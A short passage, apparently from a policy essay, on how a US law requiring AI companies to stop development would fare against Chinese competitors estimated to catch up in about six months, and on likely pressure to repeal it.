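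An American law would remove most of the disadvantage that a company would face against its American competitors if it stopped first. The law would not bind Chinese companies, which Scher and colleagues estimate could catch up in about six months. After that, the companies that had obeyed the law would have a strong argument for repealing it, and the Pentagon would probably make the same argument to Congress.
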